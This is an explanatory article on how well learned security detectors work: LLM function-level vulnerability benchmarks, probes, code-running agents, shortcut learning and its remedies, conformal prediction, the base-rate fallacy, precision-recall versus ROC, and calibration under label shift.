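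Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested 68 language models on pairs without fine-tuning them, including some of the strongest commercial models available in the first half of the year. Each model read one function at a time and had to state a verdict, with no access to the rest of the program. The researchers repeated each question three times and took the majority verdict. These are the results for five of the models on 1,000 pairs:

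| Model | Flagged only the vulnerable version | Flagged both | Flagged neither | Flagged only the patched version | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.590 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.524 |

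GPT-5.2 had the best F1 score of the five, although it correctly told the two versions apart in only a ninth of the pairs. A program that flags each function at random with probability *p* has an F1 score of 2*p*/(1 + 2*p*) on this test, which rises to 0.667 when it flags every function. Across seven commercially hosted models and six sets of pairs, F1 scores correlated at 0.86 with how often a model flagged both versions, but at only 0.16 with how often it got the pair right. Ranking the models by F1 therefore mostly ranks them by how readily they flag functions.

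The share of correct pairs can mislead too. The random program gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so a coin toss scores 25%, which is better than 65 of the 68 models. But it reverses a pair just as often as it gets one right. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones, which gives the random program zero on average. For 37 of the 68 models, the result was too close to zero to distinguish from chance. Yet 64 of the 68 gave both versions the same answer more often than chance would explain, so they weren't answering at random. They mostly responded to what the two versions share, so the patch seldom changed the verdict.

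This is strong evidence that most of the models can't reliably judge a single function, but it doesn't show that the best ones have no understanding of the patch. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the two versions different verdicts in 196 of the 1,000 pairs, and it flagged the right one in 177 of those, or 90%. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, was right in 65% of the pairs where its verdicts differed.

The function alone may not be enough to label some pairs correctly. In the buffer example, another part of the program might check the name's length before calling the function, and then the original would be safe too. A reader who sees only one function lacks context, as VulDeePecker does with its 50-token excerpts. Cichoń and Dmitruk acknowledge this. Nobody has measured how well human experts do on their pairs.

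### Information that doesn't reach the verdict

The models' activations contain more information about the patch than their answers do. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained probes to rank the two versions of each pair and tested them on software projects left out of training. On pairs of similar length, the typical probe ranked the vulnerable version as more dangerous 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a method that only counts words. The stated verdicts of the six models they compared in detail ranked the versions correctly only 50–57% of the time across all pairs.

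However, most patches add code. When the researchers tested the probes on 125 pairs in which the patch removed code, the typical probe was right only 55% of the time. It had evidently learned in part to recognise added code, such as an extra check, which often accompanies a fix but isn't what makes code safe.

*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in eight code models. Averaging the differences in activations between vulnerable functions and their patched versions gave a single direction for scoring code. On new pairs, the vulnerable version scored higher 87–88% of the time. A probe that had to judge functions separately scored a random vulnerable function above a random safe one only 65% of the time.

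Both results can hold at once. Suppose a function's score ranges from 0 to 100 and depends mostly on what the function does, while a vulnerability adds 5. The vulnerable version then always scores higher than its patched version, but a score of 60 on its own is little evidence of whether a function is vulnerable. Melo and colleagues suggest using such scores in code review, where the reviewer has both the old and new versions. They also warn that the direction may partly reflect how programmers edit code in general. To check that, they would need many pairs of edits unrelated to security, and few such collections exist for C.

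*SAGE* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that a model's activations contain faint signs of a vulnerability, which make up less than 5% of their magnitude in the deeper layers. The researchers were presenting a method for amplifying those signs, so they had a reason to look for this explanation. Even so, three research groups have now found information about vulnerabilities in models that the models' ordinary outputs fail to use. Whether that counts as understanding depends on the sense of the word. It is some evidence of an internal representation, but it is of little use to someone who sees only the verdict.

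### Systems that can run the code

The same kind of technology has also found real vulnerabilities. Melo and colleagues cite two 2026 Anthropic reports, on its model Claude Mythos Preview and on a security programme called Project Glasswing, as evidence that language models can find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, but a zero-day is easier to check than a benchmark score because the software's makers can examine the flaw themselves.

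The poor results on pairs don't show that such systems can't work. Huang and colleagues tested small models fine-tuned to judge one function in one attempt. Cichoń and Dmitruk's 68 models did not include Claude Mythos Preview, and the stronger models they did test had no tools. An agent that searches for vulnerabilities can read the functions that call the suspicious one, look up what a library does, and return to the question after a wrong guess. That gives it some of the information that a single function leaves out. In one system that Cichoń and Dmitruk mention, several agents first write down how the code should behave. That system got 64% of PrimeVul's pairs right, while no single model they tested got more than 18% of the pairs they drew from PrimeVul.

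An agent can also run the program. In the buffer example, it could send a 100-byte name to each version of the software, built with a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory. The original version writes past the end of the buffer, and the sanitizer reports where. The patched version returns an error. A model that had flagged both versions would then have a reason to withdraw its flag on the patched one, even if it could not tell which was vulnerable by reading the code. Setting the input and watching the result is an intervention in Pearl's sense. It also provides a record of what the program does, which Bender and Koller's imagined system lacked.

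A score of 0.97 summarises how the code resembles earlier examples, and someone who doubts it has little to check. An input that makes the program fail is evidence about that program, and a developer can rerun it. This evidence is just as good if the model flagged the function for a bad reason, such as a risky-looking name. Cichoń and Dmitruk used the same idea to improve their labels. They reproduced 133 of the vulnerabilities in their dataset under a sanitizer and took many others from a public collection of reproduced vulnerabilities.

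Running the code also has limits. If the agent finds no input that causes a failure, the code may still be vulnerable, because the agent may not have tried the right one. A failure in a test set-up may also be impossible for an attacker to cause in the finished product, for example if the agent called the function directly and bypassed a check elsewhere. Some flaws, such as showing one customer another's bank statement, don't cause a crash, so the agent has to know what the program was supposed to do to recognise them.

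Finding a confirmed vulnerability is also weaker evidence of understanding than it might seem. Fuzzers have found many vulnerabilities by feeding software huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes, and nobody thinks they understand the code. An agent that finds a flaw in a few well-chosen attempts has probably represented something about how the program works, whereas one that needs a million attempts may not have. Either way, the developer fixing the flaw can rely on the failing input.

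## What can be done about wrong cues and blind spots?

Most alarms are harder to confirm than a vulnerability that makes a program crash, so developers also try to improve the detector. They can look for the cues it uses, change how they train it, or let it return no verdict. Users can also check its verdicts against other evidence.

### Finding the cues a detector uses

An explanation method estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a detector's verdict. LIME, one of the best known, needs no access to the detector's inner workings. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes how LIME removes words from a text, puts them back, and records how the score changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and the largest weights mark the words that mattered most for that text.

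Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a neural network's output score back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it according to how much each contributed. At the end, the score is spread over the pixels or words of the input. The resulting heat maps can reveal plain mistakes, such as an image classifier recognising horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

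*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, tested whether explanations help people find a fault in a classifier. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The classifier got two wrong, calling a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

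That is a large change, but no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. The students also judged only a flawed classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations would have lowered their trust in a good one too. And snow is much easier to notice than a misplaced byte in a network recording.

A second experiment in the paper tested whether explanations help people choose the better of two classifiers. The researchers trained both to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One used the original posts, whose headers and author names gave away the topic, and the other used posts with many such clues removed. The first classifier scored higher on held-out posts (94.0% to 88.6%) but lower on websites about the same two subjects (57.3% to 69.0%). Anyone choosing by the held-out score would have picked the classifier that did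 worse on the websites, but people with no training in machine learning usually picked the better one after comparing explanations of the classifiers' predictions.

Explanations can also miss a cue. Suppose a filter flags any message that contains "prize" or "winner". If a message contains both, removing either word doesn't change the result, so a method that removes one word at a time will rate both as unimportant. LIME removes several at once, which helps. The VPN detector had a similar problem on a larger scale, because dozens of bytes contained the same clue. Heat maps can look convincing even when they contain little information about the network. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced much the same heat map.

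It is safer to treat an explanation as a guess about the cue and then test it by changing the cue, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the side markers on X-rays. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, took both steps with an image classifier. They searched its weights for concepts that had become tied to the wrong class, so they didn't need any pictures on which the classifier failed. Among other links, they found one between firemen and the class "fire truck". They then generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. The classifier recognised the bird in all of the first set but in only 5.3% of the second, 93.4% of which it called fire trucks.

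Their method requires a model that represents words and inputs in the same way. It also requires a word for the cue, and most byte patterns in a malicious file don't have one. More generally, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes finding spurious correlations as a significant challenge for current interpretability methods.

### Training against a known shortcut

Once developers know the cue, they can try to delete it from the data. In the code-authorship experiment, both methods recovered most of their accuracy after the researchers removed the pasted templates. But a cue may have many copies, or be too mixed up with the rest of the input to remove. In those cases, developers can change the training objective.

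Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all examples, while worst-group training, usually called group DRO, minimises it in whichever group does worst:

$$\min_f\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad\min_f\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

A group *g* contains the *n*<sub>g</sub> examples that share a label and a value of the cue. The invented app collection has four groups, one for each combination of label and store. The store rule is wrong on 3% of all apps but on 100% of the malware from the official store. The behaviour rule is wrong on 15% of every group. The store rule therefore has a lower average error than the behaviour rule but a higher worst-group error.

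The standard test is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds that match the type of bird 95% of the time. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, who created Waterbirds, found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) that worst-group training alone was not enough. Once a large network has memorised even the rare pictures, its error on the training pictures is zero in every group, so worst-group training has nothing left to improve. On a collection of celebrity faces, accuracy in the worst group was 41.1% with both ordinary and worst-group training. With a strong penalty that prevented memorisation, it rose to 86.7% for worst-group training and fell to 37.8% for ordinary training.

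Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tried a method that takes less computation. The early layers of a network compute features, and the last layer weighs them. They suspected that networks trained on Waterbirds had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background. To check, they trained a network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. It scored 38.4% in its worst group on ordinary test pictures, but 94% when the same kinds of bird appeared on plain grey. So they kept a trained network's features and replaced its last layer with a new one, trained on a small set with equal numbers of pictures from each group.

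| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Ordinary training on a balanced subset | 89.1% | not given |
| Worst-group training | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| New last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% |

All three remedies helped a lot, although training on a balanced subset discards most of the data. The size of the gain depends partly on the baseline, since Sagawa and colleagues got only 63.7% in the worst group with their own ordinary training. Average accuracy fell by about four points because the background helps on most of these pictures. The trade-off was similar for a detector of toxic online comments, which tends to treat any mention of certain religions or other groups as a sign of toxicity. A new last layer raised its accuracy in the worst group from 55.6% to 70.1% and lowered its average accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2%.

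Retraining only a model's last layer can't help it use a feature that the earlier layers never learned. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

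All these methods also need examples on which the shortcut fails, and someone has to label them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the methods with few such examples. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, and the rarest group had 8 for training and 2 for choosing between versions of the model. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the choice was close to guesswork. Training a new last layer brought only moderate gains, but this method was at a disadvantage because they had to build its balanced set from 32 of the network's own training images.

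The most consistent method in that study generated altered images, had an expert judge them, and trained on the ones that fooled the model. It was best in six of nine tests. Bender helped develop the method, and the "expert" was another network trained on balanced data, so an independent trial with human experts might be less favourable. The researchers also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering heat maps. On some datasets this took so much adjustment that they doubted anyone who didn't already know the cue could have done it.

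### Training when nobody knows the cue

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, needs only data from several sources. It looks for features that have the same relation to the label in all of them:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e}R_e(w\circ\phi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\phi)\;\text{ for every source } e$$

In this formula φ computes the features, *w* is the final classifier that uses them, and *R*<sub>e</sub> is the average penalty on source *e*. Suppose 97% of apps from unofficial stores are malware in one archive and 60% in another, while 85% of apps that behave suspiciously are malware in both. No single score for "unofficial store" is best in both archives, so the constraint excludes that feature and keeps suspicious behaviour. But if the malware in both archives had been collected with the same bias, the store would look just as stable as behaviour, and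 IRM would keep it.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared IRM, worst-group training and six other methods with ordinary training on DomainBed, a suite of seven image collections. Each collection draws on several sources, such as photographs, sketches and cartoons. The researchers trained on all the sources but one, tested on the one left out, and tuned every method equally thoroughly, which required training 45,900 networks. Average accuracy was 67.0% for ordinary training, 66.0% for IRM, 65.5% for worst-group training and 67.2% for the best method. Both researchers had helped invent IRM, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

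Choosing a method's settings is part of the difficulty. In a test on digits whose colour was a misleading clue to the label, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5% when the researchers chose the settings using labelled data from the new source. When they used only data from the training sources, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. A developer who doesn't know where a detector will be used has only the training sources to choose with.

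Newer comparisons are mixed but mostly agree. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a finding from the same year that better-tuned ordinary training beat all recent methods on DomainBed. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals, and found that specialised methods were usually only slightly better than ordinary training. At judging the sentiment of a recording, the best specialised method scored 66.6%, against 65.6% for ordinary training. The gain was much larger for diagnosing motor faults, where the best scored 78.2% against 69.9%. But the method that did best at recognising actions in kitchen videos came last on motor faults, below ordinary training.

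Other results from 2026 show how much depends on the set-up. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a newer method, SAGM, scored 86.4% on one of DomainBed's collections, while ordinary training scored 83.8% and IRM 81.1%. The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gained two to four points when most of the network stayed fixed. In a single test that trained the whole network, the method scored 95.0% and ordinary training 95.1%.

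Waterbirds and DomainBed give different impressions because they pose different problems. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests that special training works best when the false cue is simple and its relation to the label changes strongly between groups. The background in Waterbirds is such a cue, while the differences between DomainBed's sources are subtler and more numerous. Malware detectors probably face both problems. A developer who knows that the store is a false cue has good options, but none of these comparisons suggests that a training method will reliably protect against a cue nobody has thought of.

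### Withholding a verdict

One option is to let a detector withhold its answer when a program is unfamiliar, for instance when its features are far from those of the nearest training examples. In the one-feature example, this check would catch the program with ten connections per second but not the quiet spyware. It would also stop a lot of harmless new software. It doesn't protect against shortcuts, because if a detector relies on whether an app comes from the official store, any app from that store would pass the check.

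Developers should test how well a model separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and right answers from wrong ones, separately from its accuracy. Dong and colleagues found that some methods that improved accuracy made their models worse at making these distinctions.

Another option is for the detector to abstain when its score is near the middle and pass the case to a person. Suppose the company's app detector gives a verdict only when its score is below 10% or above 90%. In the original collection, it would classify the 16,580 apps whose two cues agree and misclassify about 90 of them, so its error rate on the apps it judged would fall from 3% to 0.5%. An analyst would review the other 3,420 apps, 17% of the total.

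Abstaining would matter more on the phones that accept only official apps. The detector would send 85% of the malware to an analyst instead of calling it harmless. The analyst would also have to examine 15% of the harmless apps, or 1,500 out of every 10,000.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose such cut-offs with a mathematical guarantee. The developer sets aside *n* labelled cases that played no part in training, called calibration cases. Each case gets a score for how wrong the detector was, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label. For a guarantee of being right at least 90% of the time, the developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one in position 0.9(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 99 calibration cases, that is the 90th score.

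For a new case, the detector reports every label whose number is no higher than the cut-off. The result may be one label, both, or neither. Reporting both amounts to abstaining. If *C*(*X*) is the set of labels reported for input *X*, and α is the error rate that the developer will accept, the guarantee is

$$P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big)\;\ge\;1-\alpha$$

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, which means that all orderings of the *n* + 1 cases are equally probable. The new case's number is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even for a poor detector, but such a detector will often have to report both labels.

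The guarantee holds on average across all cases, so it may not hold for the cases the user cares about. When malware is rare, a detector can meet the guarantee by always reporting "harmless". Developers can avoid this by calibrating separately on malicious and harmless cases, if they have enough labelled malware.

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose the company calibrates its app detector on the original collection and sets the guarantee at 90%. The detector will then report a label only if it gives that label a probability of at least 85%. For every app from the official store, it reports only "harmless", which is right 97% of the time in the original collection. On the official-only phones, it still calls every app harmless, including the malicious ones. If a fifth of the apps there are malicious, it is right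 80% of the time instead of the guaranteed 90%.

Asking for 99% would help, because the detector would report both labels for official apps that behave suspiciously, and an analyst could look at them. But it would still call 15% of the malware harmless, and overall it would be right 97% of the time instead of the 99% requested. Nobody would see this shortfall without labelled cases from those phones. Some versions of the method correct for a known change in the inputs, but a company seldom knows in advance how malware will change. It can recalibrate on recent cases, but their labels arrive late, which also hampers retraining.

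### Combining different kinds of evidence

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and a company raises an alarm if either of them does. The share of attacks that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss})=m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

where *m* is 10% and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are unrelated, the pair misses 1% of attacks. With a correlation of 0.5 it misses 5.5%, and if both always miss the same attacks it misses 10%, so the second detector adds nothing. False alarms add up as well. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases and these errors are unrelated, the pair flags about 2%.

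Two learned detectors often make the same mistakes. If both trained on AndroZoo, they could both have learned to recognise the store an app came from. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers all did badly on pixelated photographs, so a vote among them would probably have done badly too. Detectors can also inherit blind spots from their labels. The detector trained on EMBER2024 learned "malicious" from the verdicts of antivirus products, so a company that adds it to one of those products may gain less than it expects.

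Malware signatures miss new threats, but they still catch old ones that a learned detector no longer detects after retraining. Provenance records show where a file came from, who signed it, and which program launched it. This evidence doesn't depend on whether the file resembles earlier malware. However, attackers can steal signing keys, and many harmless files are unsigned.

The store an app came from is itself a provenance record. It can be useful as separate evidence, because an analyst knows to ignore it on phones that use only one store. The analyst can't remove its influence once it is part of a detector's score.

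Human investigation helps if the investigator looks at evidence the detector didn't have. For example, an analyst can find out what a program did on the network, or ask the employee who installed it. An analyst who sees only the score and a list of suspicious features will tend to repeat the detector's mistakes.

### What to ask for

A buyer or reviewer can ask for the following checks. The early ones need little more than the developer's records, and the later ones need new tests.

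1. Find out where the positive and negative training examples came from, who labelled them, and whether the source, date or file format alone would predict the label.
2. Compare the detector with a simple baseline on the same test.
3. Ask for results on cases that are newer than the training data and come from a source that wasn't used in training.
4. Ask for both error rates in each important group, at the threshold that will be used in practice, along with the number of cases in each group.
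5. Change a suspected cue while leaving the target alone, then change the target while leaving the cue alone, and see which one changes the verdict.
6. Find out what the detector does with unfamiliar inputs, how often it abstains, and who will handle those cases.
7. Ask how recently the developer retrained and recalibrated it, and how long correct labels take to arrive.
8. Run it on attacks that the existing tools missed, and count how many it catches.

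## How likely is it that an alarm is true?

The share of a detector's alarms that are true depends on its two error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are real targets.

Suppose an intrusion detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. On a small network with 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless events, it flags 99 attacks and 100 harmless events, so about half of its alarms are true. On a large network with 100 attacks and 10 million harmless events, it flags 99 attacks and 100,000 harmless events, so only about one alarm in a thousand is true. The detector's error rates are the same on both networks, but the large one produces a thousand times as many false alarms because it has a thousand times as many harmless events.

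If *t* is the true-positive rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate, Bayes' rule gives the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are true:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{t\,b}{t\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

Here *tb* is the share of all events that are attacks and raise an alarm, and *f*(1 − *b*) is the share that are harmless and raise one. Precision is one half when the two are equal. On the large network *b* is 1 in 100,000, so the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000 for precision to reach one half. Catching the last attack at the current rate would hardly help, because it would add one true alarm to 100,000 false ones.

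The same arithmetic applies to spam filters, which succeed partly because spam is common. In the test week of Sahami and colleagues' filter, a fifth of the mail was junk, and 36 of the 39 flagged messages (92%) were junk. If only one message in 1,000 had been junk, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 4.5%.

### Axelsson's argument

People often judge an alarm by the detector's error rates and ignore the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied this idea to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and developed it further in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He began with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has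 only about a 1% chance of having it.

He then imagined a site with a few dozen workstations and a single security officer, who probably had other duties. The workstations together produce a million log entries a day. He counted every ten entries as one event, which makes 100,000 events a day, and assumed that two of them were intrusions. The table applies Bayes' rule to these assumptions.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision if it catches every intrusion | Precision if it catches 70% |
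|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |

Precision varies much more between rows than between the last two columns. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit how useful an intrusion detector can be. He set a target of one false alarm per 100,000 events while catching 70% of intrusions.

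At this site, an event that raises no alarm is almost certainly harmless, but only because intrusions are so rare.

In the 2000 paper, Axelsson compared published test results with his target, choosing the most favourable figures where a test reported several. Some systems, including all the anomaly detectors (those that flag unusual behaviour), had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. He estimated that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be true. The best systems came close to the target. One of these was the top performer in a large test for DARPA, the US defence research agency, but Axelsson suspected that the harmless traffic in that test had varied too little to cause many false alarms. He concluded that proving that detectors couldn't meet his target would take as much work as showing that they could.

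Axelsson called his probabilities subjective, and the figure of 1 in 100,000 also depends on what counts as an event. If the site grouped its events into 1,000 sessions of 100 events each, a false-positive rate of about 1 in 500 sessions would be enough for half the alarms to be true. Either way, the officer would see about two false alarms a day alongside the two true ones. Buyers comparing products should ask for false alarms per day, because suppliers may quote rates for different units. Axelsson also assumed that each intrusion affects only one event, but an intruder who stays for weeks gives the detector many more chances to detect the intrusion.

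More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reported that most machine-learning detectors still had false-positive rates of around 1 in 100, and rarely as low as 1 in 1,000. Even at the lower rate, at most 2% of alarms at Axelsson's site would be true. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 security papers and found the base-rate fallacy clearly present in 10% of them. But 77% of the authors who answered their survey thought the fallacy was frequent in the field, and 46% thought it was easy to avoid.

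### Why accuracy and ROC curves hide the problem

As in the Android malware tests, accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when most cases are harmless. On the large network, the detector classifies 99% of events correctly, while a program that never raises an alarm classifies 99.999% correctly.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give the example of a classifier that catches 60% of targets and wrongly flags 40% of other cases. With 10 targets and 10 other cases, it flags 6 targets and 4 others, so its precision is 60%. With 5 targets and 15 other cases, it flags 3 targets and 6 others, so its precision falls to 33%, although its accuracy is still 60%.

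A ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It gives much more information than a single accuracy figure, but it has the same blind spot. Each rate describes only attacks or only harmless events, so the curve doesn't change when harmless events become a thousand times more common. Suppose the intrusion detector can run at any of three thresholds:

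| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision, small network | Precision, large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 99.9% | 41% |

The first two columns give points on the ROC curve, which is the same for both networks and looks excellent. On a plot 10 centimetres wide, a false-positive rate of 1% is a millimetre from the left edge and a rate of 0.001% is a thousandth of a millimetre from it, so the difference that matters most on the large network is too small to see. Axelsson had to cut off the horizontal axis at 1 in 10,000 to show how the best systems compared with his target.

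A precision-recall curve plots precision against the true-positive rate, so it uses the first column and one of the last two. The large network's curve shows that when the detector catches 99% of attacks, almost all of its alarms are false. A detector that flags events at random has a precision equal to the base rate, which gives the curve a natural baseline. On the large network the base rate is 0.001%, so even a precision of 0.1% is about a hundred times better than chance.

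The curve depends on the mix of cases in the test. If a developer tests on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, precision will look far better than it will be in use, as happened with MaMaDroid's published score. A buyer can correct for this by taking *t* and *f* from the test and putting them into the formula with the expected base rate.

Researchers often reduce each curve to the area under it. For a ROC curve, the area is the chance that a random target scores higher than a random harmless case, the measure that David and Fomin used for their probes. Many papers claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better measure when targets are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 papers making this claim, 167 of them without citing anything, and argued that it is wrong as a general rule. They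 showed that

$$\text{ROC area}=1-\mathbb{E}\big[F(T)\big],\qquad \text{precision-recall area}=1-(1-b)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F(T)}{A(T)}\right]$$

where *T* is the score of a randomly chosen target, *F*(*T*) is the share of harmless cases that score above it, and *A*(*T*) is the share of all cases that do. *A*(*T*) is small when *T* is high, so dividing by it gives extra weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. The ROC area gives the same weight to mistakes anywhere.

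The choice between the two areas therefore depends on which mistakes do more harm. McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area when misses are more harmful, as in early cancer screening, and the precision-recall area when false alarms are. They also warn that the precision-recall area can be unfair, because it can favour improvements for groups in which targets are more common. The precision-recall curve itself is still a good way to show what a detector would do in use, and their criticism doesn't apply to it. For a network with very few attacks, Arp and colleagues suggest measuring the ROC area only up to the highest false-positive rate that the operator could handle.

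### When a score of 0.9 means nine in ten

Many detectors give a score that looks like a probability. The scores are calibrated if nine in ten of the cases that score 0.9 are real targets, half of those that score 0.5 are, and so on:

$$P\big(Y=1\mid s(X)=s\big)=s$$

Developers can check calibration by sorting test cases into bins by score and counting the real targets in each bin. But a well-calibrated detector isn't necessarily useful. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) points out that a detector is calibrated if it gives every case the same score, equal to the base rate.

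Label shift, the change in base rate described earlier, can also break calibration. Suppose a developer tests a detector on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless events, and 90 of the attacks and 10 of the harmless events score about 0.9, as they should if the detector is calibrated. On a customer's network, only one event in 1,000 is an attack, so 1,000 attacks come with 999,000 harmless events. If attacks and harmless events each look the way they did in the test, 90 attacks and 9,990 harmless events will score about 0.9. Fewer than 1% of the events with that score are attacks. The developer's test couldn't have shown this, because it used the same even mix as the training data.

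Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, gave an early description of the problem and a simple procedure for correcting the scores. If *b* is the base rate in training and *b*′ the base rate in use, the odds calculation from the label-shift example becomes

$$s'=\frac{s\,\dfrac{b'}{b}}{s\,\dfrac{b'}{b}+(1-s)\,\dfrac{1-b'}{1-b}}$$

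With *s* = 0.9, *b* = 0.5 and *b*′ = 0.001, this gives

$$s'=\frac{0.9\times0.002}{0.9\times0.002+0.1\times1.998}=\frac{0.0018}{0.2016}\approx0.009$$

which matches the count of 90 attacks among 10,080 events. An event would need an original score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being an attack. The correction leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it doesn't make the detector any better at telling attacks from harmless events.

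The correction works only if attacks and harmless events each look the same as they did in training. It would have left the lottery company's score for "prize" at 95%, because the share of spam there had stayed the same and only the ordinary mail had changed.

The user also needs to know the new base rate. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the example of a bank that uses its fraud detector on a new type of credit card. The bank may have too few fraud cases to train a new detector but enough data to estimate how common fraud is. It is even possible to estimate the base rate without any new labels. If the detector flags a share *a* of all events, then *a* = *tb*′ + *f*(1 − *b*′), so

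$$b'=\frac{a-f}{t-f}$$

Podkopaev and Ramdas used an estimator of this kind in simulations and got almost the same calibration as with the true base rate, but the targets in those simulations were common. If the 99%/1% detector flags 1.01% of events, the formula implies that about one event in 10,000 is an attack. But if the true false-positive rate is 1.01% instead of 1%, there may be no attacks at all. For rare attacks, the operator will therefore usually have to estimate the base rate from investigated cases. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) is a recent attempt to improve base-rate estimates.

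A language model that classifies text without training for that task has no training set to take *b* from. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) estimated the base rates implicit in such models' answers. The estimated rates were close to the real share of each label on a collection of customer requests, but on HateXplain, a hate speech collection, about a quarter of the total probability was on the wrong labels. The paper also points out that rescaling can't repair a score of exactly zero, since zero times anything is zero.

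### When a mostly false alarm is worth checking

Low precision doesn't by itself make a detector useless. If a check costs *c* and catching an attack saves *L*, checking an alarm is worthwhile on average when

$$\text{precision}\times L>c$$

Suppose an attack on the large network costs $50,000 if nobody catches it, and a $5 automatic scan can determine whether an alarm is true. Scanning all 100,098 alarms costs about $500,000 and prevents 99 attacks, which saves $4.95 million. The detector is well worth having, even though 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false. Checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $49 an alarm. If an analyst checks them at $100 an alarm, the company spends about $10 million to save $4.95 million.

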